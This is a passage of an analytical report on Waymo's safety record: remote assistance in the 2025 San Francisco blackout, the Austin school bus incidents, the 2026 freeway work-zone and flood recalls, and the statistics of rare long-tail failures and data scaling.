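An overall crash rate mostly reflects the common kinds of crash. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, of which 99 are of familiar kinds and one follows a novel emergency. A driving system with 85% fewer of the familiar crashes but five times as many of the novel ones would have about 15 familiar crashes and five novel ones, so its total would still be about 80% lower. These numbers are invented, but they show that a system can have a low overall crash rate and still perform poorly in situations that are new to it.

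Scenario tests do not fully solve this problem. Kusano and colleagues draw their scenarios from human crashes and near-crashes, Waymo's own driving data and expert judgment, so an emergency that nobody has recorded or imagined will not be included. They also compare performance across groups of related scenarios and do not require the software to beat NIEON in each scenario.

Crash reports and staged tests mostly miss early action, but a fleet's crash rate reflects it because each prevented crash lowers the rate. Waymo's low rate is therefore good evidence that its cars often avoid dangerous situations in ordinary traffic, even though one of them probably missed a simple chance to do so on 24th Street.

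## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 and the limits of remote help

In Santa Monica, a remote assistance agent called 911 and later directed the robotaxi to the side of the road, but could do nothing about the collision. Other difficult situations last for minutes, which leaves time to consult someone in an operations centre, who may have the judgment to find a third option if the car does not. A blackout in San Francisco and a school bus stop in Austin, Texas, tested that idea within a month of each other.

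### What a remote agent sees and does

A Waymo car requests help when its software finds a situation ambiguous, for example when traffic cones could be closing either of two lanes. Agents do not watch the cars continuously. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo wrote that a car may send a request even when it could confidently proceed, as an extra check. The software usually resolves the question before an agent answers.

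According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the agent can watch and rewind live video from the car's exterior cameras and view a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The agent can also answer a question, mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. In one of Waymo's examples, the agent guides the car to use a private driveway so that a truck can get past on a blocked, narrow street. Waymo's software normally avoids driveways, so the agent is supplying a third option of the rule-breaking kind.

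The software checks each proposed path against what the sensors detect and can delay or refuse it. Agents cannot steer or brake, except that Waymo has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. By February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. Tesla's operators can drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for its fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). About half worked in the Philippines, while an American team dealt with collisions and the police. Nobody outside the companies knows how much the cars depend on this help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their agents intervene, and all seven refused to answer, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

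### Why an agent cannot prevent a crash

A signal between a Waymo car and an agent typically takes 0.15 seconds each way if the agent is in the United States and 0.25 seconds if the agent is abroad. Sending video to the agent and getting an answer back therefore takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, plus the time the agent needs to think. In Santa Monica, the robotaxi probably braked from 17 to 6 mph in only about 0.6 seconds.

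The agent's reaction takes longer than the transmission. Even an agent in the United States who was already watching and reacted as quickly as the Iowa drivers, in just under a second, could not affect the car for about 1.3 seconds. A car at 30 mph travels 17 metres in that time. Waymo's agents are not already watching. In its letter, Waymo gives their average response time as "a matter of seconds" and states that it did not design these requests for avoiding collisions.

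An agent can therefore add an option only if the car can safely wait for the answer.

### The evening of 20 December

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Drivers are supposed to stop at a dark signal and take turns, as they would at a four-way stop. Waymo programmed its cars to do the same, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

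Sometimes, however, the software asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to cross, and the car stayed where it was until the reply came. According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm Waymo started returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and the agents fell behind. The filing does not explain the timing, though the sun had just set. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park cars or call them back.

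Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some news outlets counted the stops as cars and reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as Waymo had there. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to move it. Some stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the crossings at dark signals would have taken place without a two-minute wait.

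Despite that average, at least three of the remaining cars got in the way of emergency services, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026). They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets.

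### How a queue grows

Suppose that agents can answer 100 requests a minute and 150 arrive. Each minute adds 50 to the backlog, so 500 requests are waiting after ten minutes. The agents need five minutes to work through those 500, so a new request waits five minutes for an answer. In general, if requests arrive at a rate λ and agents answer them at a rate μ, with λ greater than μ, then after t minutes:

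backlog = (λ − μ) × t

wait for a new request = backlog / μ

| Requests per minute | Backlog after 10 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Very small | Seconds |
| 110 | 100 | 1 minute |
| 150 | 500 | 5 minutes |
| 200 | 1,000 | 10 minutes |

These rates are invented, since Waymo has not published its own. A company may get little warning, because the system seems to work well at 90 requests a minute, but at 110 the wait keeps growing for as long as the surge lasts. This would explain why, as Waymo says, its confirmation checks had worked during smaller outages.

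Recovery is also slow. If arrivals drop from 150 to 80 a minute, the agents reduce the backlog by only 20 a minute and need 25 minutes to clear it.

In a real queue, unlike this one, some cars resolve their own questions and leave, which shortens the wait for the others. But a waiting car also blocks the road, and the cars stuck behind it may send requests too.

### Failures that hit the whole fleet

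A company can staff an operations centre for average demand only if its cars need help at different times. If 750 cars each ask for help about once an hour, independently, they send 12 or 13 requests a minute on average and seldom more than 25. If a blackout makes each car ask once every five minutes, the average rises to 150 a minute. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) analyses the trade-off between the number of agents, the reliability of their help and the safety of the cars.

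In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith criticises how the industry sorts and assigns requests during such surges, and points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear a jam like that, somebody has to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. Sam Gebler, the president of the San Francisco firefighters' union, described the same problem to KQED, saying that when the first robotaxi in a line can't determine what to do, the ones behind it get stuck too.

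According to Fortune (2025), Koopman called the blackout an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a fault in the cars' software. That seems only partly right. Managers could have suspended the service sooner, but Waymo's software also made a car wait for a remote answer, possibly in a junction, however long it took.

The agents were also answering largely the same question, one car at a time. A single message that the power was out across the district could have replaced most of their replies.

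### What Waymo changed

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need confirmation less often at dark signals. A sudden rise in confirmation requests now alerts its staff. It also told city supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but would not say how many people it had added.

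Marking the region makes sense because the software's reports of dark signals are more likely to be correct during a blackout. Suppose glare or a blocked view makes the software report a working signal as dark at one in 10,000 junctions, and that on a normal day one signal in 10,000 is dark. About half of its reports of dark signals are then wrong, so having a person check them is sensible. If half the signals in a district are dark, only about one such report in 10,000 is wrong, so checking gains almost nothing.

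This fix works for blackouts, but an earthquake could cut the power, damage roads and bring down the phone network all at once. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Koopman told Reuters regulators should demand proof that companies could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings wants backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Koopman and Cummings would both require extra permits for fleets above a certain size.

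Waymo cars stalled again on 4 July 2026, this time without a power cut. More than 30 got stuck in the parking area for San Francisco's fireworks, and others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses. In a letter to the state's transportation secretary, Lurie argued that companies should have to show they can handle large crowds before their cars operate at such events. The city's fire and emergency departments had already suggested linking their "avoid the area" notices to Waymo's software, but Waymo's representative would not commit to that at a hearing in March.

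### School buses in Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for these buses and then drove past them.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that it had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, and that a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, the software sometimes concluded that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way and moved the car on, so the rule against holding up priority vehicles wrongly overrode the rule to wait for school buses.

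Waymo corrected the priority in an update that reached every affected car by 17 November, and in December it recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. By then, Austin's school district had documented 19 illegal passes, including one in which a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

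Waymo told KSAT that the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this respect. The district reported another violation after the update and asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. Wilkins (2025) reports in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* that Waymo declined.

On 12 January 2026, shortly before 8 am, a bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs what followed from video:

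1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, on the Waymo car's side of the road.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

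Nobody was hurt.

### Why the agent's answer prevailed

The NTSB's preliminary findings do not explain the agent's mistake. Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or saw outdated images. Neither seems likely, because the agent worked in Michigan and a delay of a fraction of a second would not hide lights that had been flashing while several cars went by. The agent may instead have rushed. Waymo says in its letter that exchanges typically last only seconds and that it judges agents on speed as well as accuracy.

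It is also unclear why the car acted on the answer, since every company told Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. One explanation is that the software can reject a proposed path, for example because a cyclist is about to enter it, but an answer to a factual question doesn't propose a path. The road past the bus may also have been physically clear.

A wrong answer can also outweigh a correct first impression if the software trusts agents too much. Suppose the software is 95% sure that the bus's signals are active, and that agents answer this question wrongly once in 100 times. After a "no", the chance that the signals are active is:

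(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

The software would now estimate a 16% chance that the bus's signals were active, and a planner that acted on the likelier possibility would drive on. But that risk is far too high when children may be crossing and the car could wait a little longer. A safer design would let a remote agent's answer keep the car stopped, but would not let the car move on a single "no" while the cameras still showed stop arms.

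In this case the car had already stopped correctly, and the human agent's reply undid that. In San Francisco, the software also had the right rule for a dark signal, but waiting for confirmation kept cars from applying it. Remote agents seem most useful when they suggest an option the software would miss, such as the driveway, and least useful when they confirm decisions that are already correct.

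The people at the scene did no better than the agent. Five human drivers with a direct view of the road passed the same bus.

### Whether the recall worked

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), it covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing the update. The NTSB had also begun looking into another illegal pass in Austin, on 25 March.

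The update could have fixed the defect Waymo described, and its cars could still have failed to wait behind school buses. The update stopped the software from ranking the bus's progress above the duty to wait. On 12 January, though, the car drove on because of a wrong answer, which needs a different fix.

Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police do not cite every driver who passes a bus.

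### When stopping is no longer safe

Waymo's software treated waiting as the cautious choice. It usually is when one car pauses for 20 seconds, but the harm grows as the wait gets longer and more cars stop, and most of it falls on people outside the cars. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer got into the car after about 30 seconds and needed nearly another minute to switch off the driving system and drive it away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes, but even a delay that short can matter to someone with a gunshot wound.

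Smith has argued for years that the industry needs a minimum standard for the state in which a car comes to rest when it cannot continue. On the industry's scale of automation, a Level 4 car must be able to reach safety without human help, while a Level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. If a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, Smith thinks it is arguably Level 3, whatever the company calls it.

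A time limit on requests for remote help would help. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars pull over if they lose a stable connection, but during the blackout the connection seems to have worked and only the answers were late. With a 30-second limit, a car waiting at a dark signal could have taken its turn as at any four-way stop, or turned off and parked.

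The same time limit would be dangerous beside a school bus, where a car should stay still until the lights stop flashing, however long the agent takes to reply. It would also have been wrong for the Cruise robotaxi that pulled over with a woman underneath it. Waymo has also had to correct the opposite error, with recalls in 2026 over cars that drove into flooded roads and closed freeway work zones. How long a car can safely wait depends on why it stopped and who is nearby, and the software has to judge both before any agent replies.

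## Waymo's freeway work zones and flooded roads in 2026

During the San Francisco blackout, some Waymo cars stood still when they could safely have moved. In the spring of 2026, others made the opposite mistake and drove into closed freeway lanes and floodwater. Waymo described the freeway and flooding problems in recall reports to NHTSA. It said the freeway incidents may have happened because the software had not recognised a work zone, or because it had put too much weight on avoiding some other hazard. In the second case, the software would have driven the car into the work zone to avoid that hazard.

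### Thirteen entries into closed freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. The industry had long assumed that freeways would be easier than cities because they have no jaywalkers and no turns across oncoming traffic, according to a Verge article quoted in Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026). Waymo's staff were more cautious. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director, noted that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds, and that construction and police activity can be different there.

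NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the early incidents. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more cars did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and entered lanes where construction was under way.

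In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade described a ride from that month. He saw construction signs, lights and distant police, and said the car "sped up". Police chased it before it left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and soon stopped its freeway service in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami (SFist, 2026). In June it recalled the software on all 3,871 of its vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. None of the 13 entries into work zones injured anyone, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

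### How a planner could choose a closed lane

In the recall report, Waymo attributes the defect to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to not recognising the work zone, or to both. The company doesn't identify the other hazards or explain how the software weighs them, so the following explanation is an inference from how planners generally work.

If traffic in the open lane brakes suddenly while a lorry is close behind the self-driving car, the car can brake hard and risk being hit from behind, or steer between two cones into the closed lane, which has the most open space. The car can fit through the gap because American guidance allows cones along a closed lane to be about 130 feet (40 metres) apart where the speed limit is 65 mph.

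A planner that weighs these dangers against each other would enter the closed lane if:

q × W < r × H

Here q is the software's estimate of the chance that the lane is a work zone, W is the penalty for driving in one, r is the chance of a collision in the open lane, and H is the penalty for that collision. In the table, r is 0.1 and H is 100, so the expected penalty for staying in the open lane is always 10. All the numbers are invented.

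| Case | q | W | Cost of entering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone recognised, high penalty | 0.9 | 50 | 45 | Stays out |
| Zone recognised, low penalty | 0.9 | 8 | 7.2 | Enters |
| Zone missed, high penalty | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | Enters |
| Zone half recognised, moderate penalty | 0.4 | 20 | 8 | Enters |

A low penalty corresponds to the wrong priorities described in Waymo's report, and a low q corresponds to the failure of recognition. Two smaller errors can also combine to produce the same result, and Waymo's wording doesn't rule this out.

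In the fallen cyclist example, the car hit a barrier because its planner's formula set too high a penalty for leaving the road. In the freeway work zones, the penalty for entering a closed lane may have been too low. One fixed penalty for leaving the normal lanes could not solve both problems, because it would have to be low for an empty verge beside a fallen cyclist and high for a coned-off lane.

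An empty lane may also be unsafe to swerve into. Sensors that have tracked a lane for several seconds can usually show that it is clear, but a closed lane may be empty for the first 100 metres and have a trench or a road crew further on. A car doing 65 mph needs about 53 metres to stop, even with good brakes on a dry road. Most drivers avoid coned-off lanes even when they see no workers, because they know the cones mean the lane is closed.

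This explanation fits at most the seven Bay Area entries. Waymo says the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closures, and it mentions no other hazard there. Slade's account could fit either cause. If the car sped up, it may have been treating the closed lane as open road, but one passenger's impression can't establish that.

### The June update

Waymo's software update made its cars better at recognising work zones, which should raise q, and gave work zones more priority over other freeway hazards, which should raise W. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a work zone. Slowing down is useful if the other two changes fail, because the braking distance is about 53 metres at 65 mph and about 8 metres at 25 mph.

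Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned work zones and to let remote assistance staff do more to help a car that had entered one. These staff take seconds to answer, so their help is useful mainly once the car has slowed or stopped.

Every affected car had the update by 29 June. Waymo says it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, while Holt (2026) reported the return on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Both dates can be right if Waymo brought freeway trips back gradually.

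### The November incidents

The problem continued after the update. According to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong about Waymo's next recall filing, eight cars failed to recognise closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles marked the closures.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) singled out two incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed work zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back all the traffic behind them in a traffic break. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways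 After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

Using the shoulder to get round a blockage breaks the rules, and people often expect a machine to miss such options. It would have been a good choice if a lorry had shed its load across the lanes, but here it defeated the purpose of the traffic break. Waymo has not explained the decision, but a planner could easily have treated the patrol cars as slow traffic with open road beyond them.

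The June update may not have covered this situation. It improved how cars responded to emergency vehicles when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, but a traffic break can happen on a freeway with no construction.

On 6 November, Waymo limited where and when its cars could drive, to keep them out of closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered a coned-off work zone. These seem to be separate from the three near Burlingame, unless the DMV or Waymo has one of the dates wrong. Waymo tightened the limits on 10 and 11 November.

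On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It made the order public on 17 November. Waymo also suspended freeway driving in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Its cars continued to carry passengers on city streets.

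On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company said that none of the closed-lane incidents had caused a collision or an injury, and that it was still working on a remedy. At the end of November, its only remedy was keeping the cars off freeways.

### Floodwater the car had detected

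The flood recall involves a simpler failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car "proceeded at reduced speed". Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that floodwater washed a Waymo car off a road in San Antonio and links that incident to the recall.

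The third option here was to stop, then turn round or wait. Even if the wet road limited braking to 5 metres per second squared, a car could stop from 40 mph in about 32 metres and from 20 mph in about 8. Waymo does not say how far away the water was when the software detected it, but the car had already slowed, so it probably had room to stop.

The reason it carried on can again only be inferred. Most water on a road is shallow, and a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. Slowing down is a reasonable compromise for a puddle, but it does little good if the water is deep enough to carry the car away. Waymo says the defect occurs on "higher speed roadways", which suggests that the software may have given more weight to the danger of stopping there.

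A remote agent could also have helped if the car had stopped before the water and waited for an answer. The recall report does not mention any request for help.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads where flooding was likely. This first remedy, which did not change how the cars drove, reached all 3,791 affected vehicles that day. NHTSA told Waymo in a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that it still had to describe a final remedy.

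Later in May, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas during extreme weather. CBS News reports that Waymo's cars had been entering flooded streets. Either the first limits were too loose, or some of the water was on slower streets, which the recall did not cover. By October, Waymo said it had fixed the problem and opened its San Antonio service to everyone using its app.

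### Keeping cars away from the hazard

Waymo first responded to both the flooding and the freeway problems by narrowing the operational design domain, which is a way to act before a car meets the hazard. A car kept off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane, even if its software misreads cones, and the company can impose this limit within hours.

But a partial limit works only if the company knows in advance where the hazard will be. Weather forecasts help with rain, and a list of planned closures could have kept the Phoenix cars off the ramps they used in April. Neither would help with a burst water main or a lane that police have just closed after a crash. The 6 November limits failed within three days, and the only restriction certain to work was to stop using freeways altogether.

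Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that losing freeways could change Waymo's routes, the length of its rides and its prices compared with Uber or Lyft. The pause could also affect safety. Crashes on city streets are usually less severe, but a longer trip with more junctions and pedestrians has more opportunities for a crash.

Restricting where the cars drive also does not fix the underlying weakness. City streets have closed lanes and police directing traffic too, so the ability Waymo's software lacked on freeways matters there as well, though mistakes are easier to correct at lower speeds.

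### One hazard fixed, or one example of it?

Waymo presents its recalls as part of steady improvement. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a spokesperson calls the November recalls "standard steps" in refining the technology for more complex driving. On this view, each recall makes the cars safer by removing one class of hazard.

An earlier recall over gates and chains fits this account well. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo says it had already identified these barriers as a weakness when NHTSA began asking about them. It released a software version in November 2024 that "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, and every car had it by 26 December. The recall of 1,212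 vehicles followed in May 2025. Waymo's report doesn't give collision rates from before and after the update, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The freeway incidents fit it less well. The cars that drove into a coned-off work zone on 9 November made much the same mistake as those in May, after an update meant to prevent it. Waymo's cars also kept passing stopped school buses after a recall. The repeated freeway mistake suggests that the software had not learned to recognise closed lanes in general, though some of the November closures may have looked different from those in the spring, and Waymo says its cars enter closed lanes only in unusual circumstances.

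The counts don't show how much the June update helped. Waymo recorded 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. By the autumn it had a larger fleet and had added Austin to its freeway markets, so the rate per mile may have fallen considerably. Outsiders can't calculate that rate unless Waymo publishes its freeway mileage for both periods. Both also include days when Waymo was restricting freeway driving.

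Waymo has also said that its cars handle more than 10,000 work zones a day. At that rate, they would have handled more than 400,000 over the 40 days in autumn, with 11 recorded wrong entries, or about one in 36,000. But many of those zones were probably on city streets. If only one in 100 was a freeway closure, the cars wrongly entered about one in 360 freeway closures.

The lack of injuries is only partly reassuring. If every entry had a 12% chance of injuring somebody, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no injuries in 24 entries. Some cars probably entered the same closure within a short time, which weakens the evidence further. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes doesn't show how dangerous the entries were either, because an entry that hurts nobody doesn't raise that rate.

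The entries came in clusters, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on 9 November. A human driver who misreads a set of cones makes one mistake, but when a fleet runs the same software, every car that arrives can repeat it. The shared software also makes this easier to fix. If the first car's entry immediately closed that stretch of freeway to the others, Waymo could prevent most of the repeats without making any car better at reading cones.

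Gates may have been an easier problem than closed freeway lanes. A gate blocks the road, so detecting it reliably is a good basis for stopping the car. A closed lane is often physically clear, and crews can mark it with many combinations of cones, signs, lorries and police cars. Engineers can keep adding arrangements to the training data and still not cover the next one a car encounters.

Waymo's second recall of 19 November also involved software that did not retain the meaning of a signal. In May, according to Tiền Phong, a Waymo car correctly stopped when signalled by a police officer directing traffic at a junction. Passing vehicles then hid the officer. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car moved off without permission and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the ones blocking its view. Waymo found that the software had stopped applying the officer's instruction when the officer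 was out of sight. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar fault when it discarded an object's tracking history after changing the object's label.

Waymo completed an update for the hand-signal fault on 6 November. A narrow fix would make the software remember a stop signal when traffic hides the officer. A more general fix would keep any instruction, including a closure sign the car had already passed, in force until something cancelled it.

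California's conditions for lifting the freeway ban could help show whether Waymo's fixes are narrow or general. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Replaying the 24 known entries with new software would show only whether Waymo had fixed those cases. A more demanding test would use closures its engineers had not seen, for example with a sign missing, cones knocked over or a patrol car in place of a barrier. Waymo could run such tests on a closed road, with a trained driver ready to brake.

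## Mobileye's search for rare failures and the statistics of the long tail

Waymo updated its software in June 2026 to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes, but they entered closed lanes again that autumn. A company that fixes each failure after it happens can make its cars safe only if new kinds of failure eventually stop appearing. Phil Koopman has argued since 2018 that this may not happen in any useful amount of time.

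In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in a system's training data, even if it looks ordinary to a person. His team found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data lacked rain and construction zones.

Some edge cases are rare combinations of ordinary things. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. But if a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. A training set can include thousands of people, poles and stop signs but not that combination.

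Thirty ordinary features of a street scene form 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and 142,506 sets of five. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that when problems arise from such combinations, patching one won't fix the others. Most combinations are harmless, though, and *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that a rare case need not be difficult, even if developers never saw it. The risk depends on how many of the remaining combinations are dangerous.

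### Two worlds with the same hazard rate

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compared two imaginary worlds after a billion miles of testing. The same comparison works with the 270 million miles Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026.

In both worlds, a car meets a hazard that its software can't handle once per 100,000 miles on average. In the short-list world there are 100 types of hazard, and each occurs once per 10 million miles. In the long-list world there are 100,000 types, and each occurs once per 10 billion miles. Over 270 million miles, a fleet in either world meets about 2,700 hazards.

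If hazards arrive at random, the expected share of types that the fleet has met at least once is:

share of types seen = 1 − e^(−m/r)

Here m is the number of miles driven and r is the average number of miles between occurrences of one type.

| Miles driven | Types seen, short list | Types seen, long list |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 63% | 0.1% |
| 270 million | Over 99.9% | 2.7% |
| 1 billion | Over 99.9% | 9.5% |
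| 10 billion | Over 99.9% | 63% |

If engineers perfectly fix every type of hazard the fleet has met in 270 million miles, almost no hazards remain in the short-list world. In the long-list world, they will have fixed about 2,660 types, but the average distance between hazards will have grown only from 100,000 miles to about 102,700.

A mixture of the two lists could be more misleading than either one, because a company could easily mistake the early gains for a trend. If half of all hazard encounters came from each list, the same fixes would double the distance between hazards to about 205,000 miles, and then progress would nearly stop.

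Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that a repair can introduce a new fault. They add that instances of the same hazard, such as flooding or Halloween costumes, often occur close together, so many cars may meet it before engineers can respond.

The mix of hazards also changes when a fleet moves to new places. *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, 2026) gives a statistical model in which the estimated crash risk can rise even though no car has crashed, because the cars now spend more time in conditions where they have been tested little.

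### Which world the evidence suggests

Counting repeats would help tell the short-list world from the long-list world. Of the 2,700 hazards, about 2,600 would repeat an earlier type in the short-list world, but only about 36 would in the long-list world. A company could also use its own logs to estimate the chance that the next hazard will be of a new type, using a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed. That chance roughly equals the share of past hazards whose type has occurred exactly once.

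Outsiders can see only part of the data on failures. Waymo's cars hit gates and chains 16 times, entered closed freeway lanes 24 times and repeatedly passed school buses. This looks more like a short list of recurring problems than a long tail of rare ones. But recalls tend to follow failures that recur, so one-off failures are easy to miss.

Measurements of traffic weakly suggest the opposite. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) found that the behaviour of both human drivers and automated cars has heavy tails, meaning that extremes are much more common than a bell curve predicts. This finding describes how far behaviour strays from normal, not how many kinds of hazard exist.

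The number of hazard types also depends partly on the software, because two hazards count as the same type if fixing how the system handles one also fixes how it handles the other. For example, closed lanes are a single type for a system that has learned from 20 arrangements of cones what a closed lane is, but a system that has learned only those 20 arrangements faces a new type whenever a road crew sets the cones out differently.

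On this evidence, some failures are probably common enough to find and fix, while an unknown number are too rare. Koopman thinks companies are easily a decade away from catching enough of them, if they ever do. He also doubts that retraining always works, and cites Waymo's school bus failures. That example is weaker than it seems because in one of the Austin incidents, the car correctly stayed stopped until a remote agent gave it a wrong answer.

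### Why scaling may be too slow

Mobileye, an Israeli company, makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Its co-founder Amnon Shashua and the computer scientist Shai Shalev-Shwartz think much of the industry relies too heavily on larger models and more data. In *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), they accept that both help but argue that the gains come too slowly.

In many kinds of machine learning, error falls as a power of the amount of data:

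error ≈ k × (amount of data)^(−α)

If error is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −α, a developer needs F^(1/α) times as much data to divide the error by F. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua take α to be 0.1 and suppose that error must fall from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶, a factor of 10,000. The data must then grow by a factor of 10⁴⁰.

They attribute exponents below 0.1 to the Chinchilla study of language models, but that study (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) estimated an exponent of about 0.28 for data, after subtracting the error that no model could remove. For driving, *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured an exponent of 0.188.

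| Exponent α | Data needed to halve the error | To divide it by 10 | To divide it by 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (classical theory) | 2 times | 10 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.28 (Chinchilla) | 12 times | 3,700 times | About 10¹⁴ times |
| 0.188 (driving) | 40 times | 210,000 times | About 10²¹ times |
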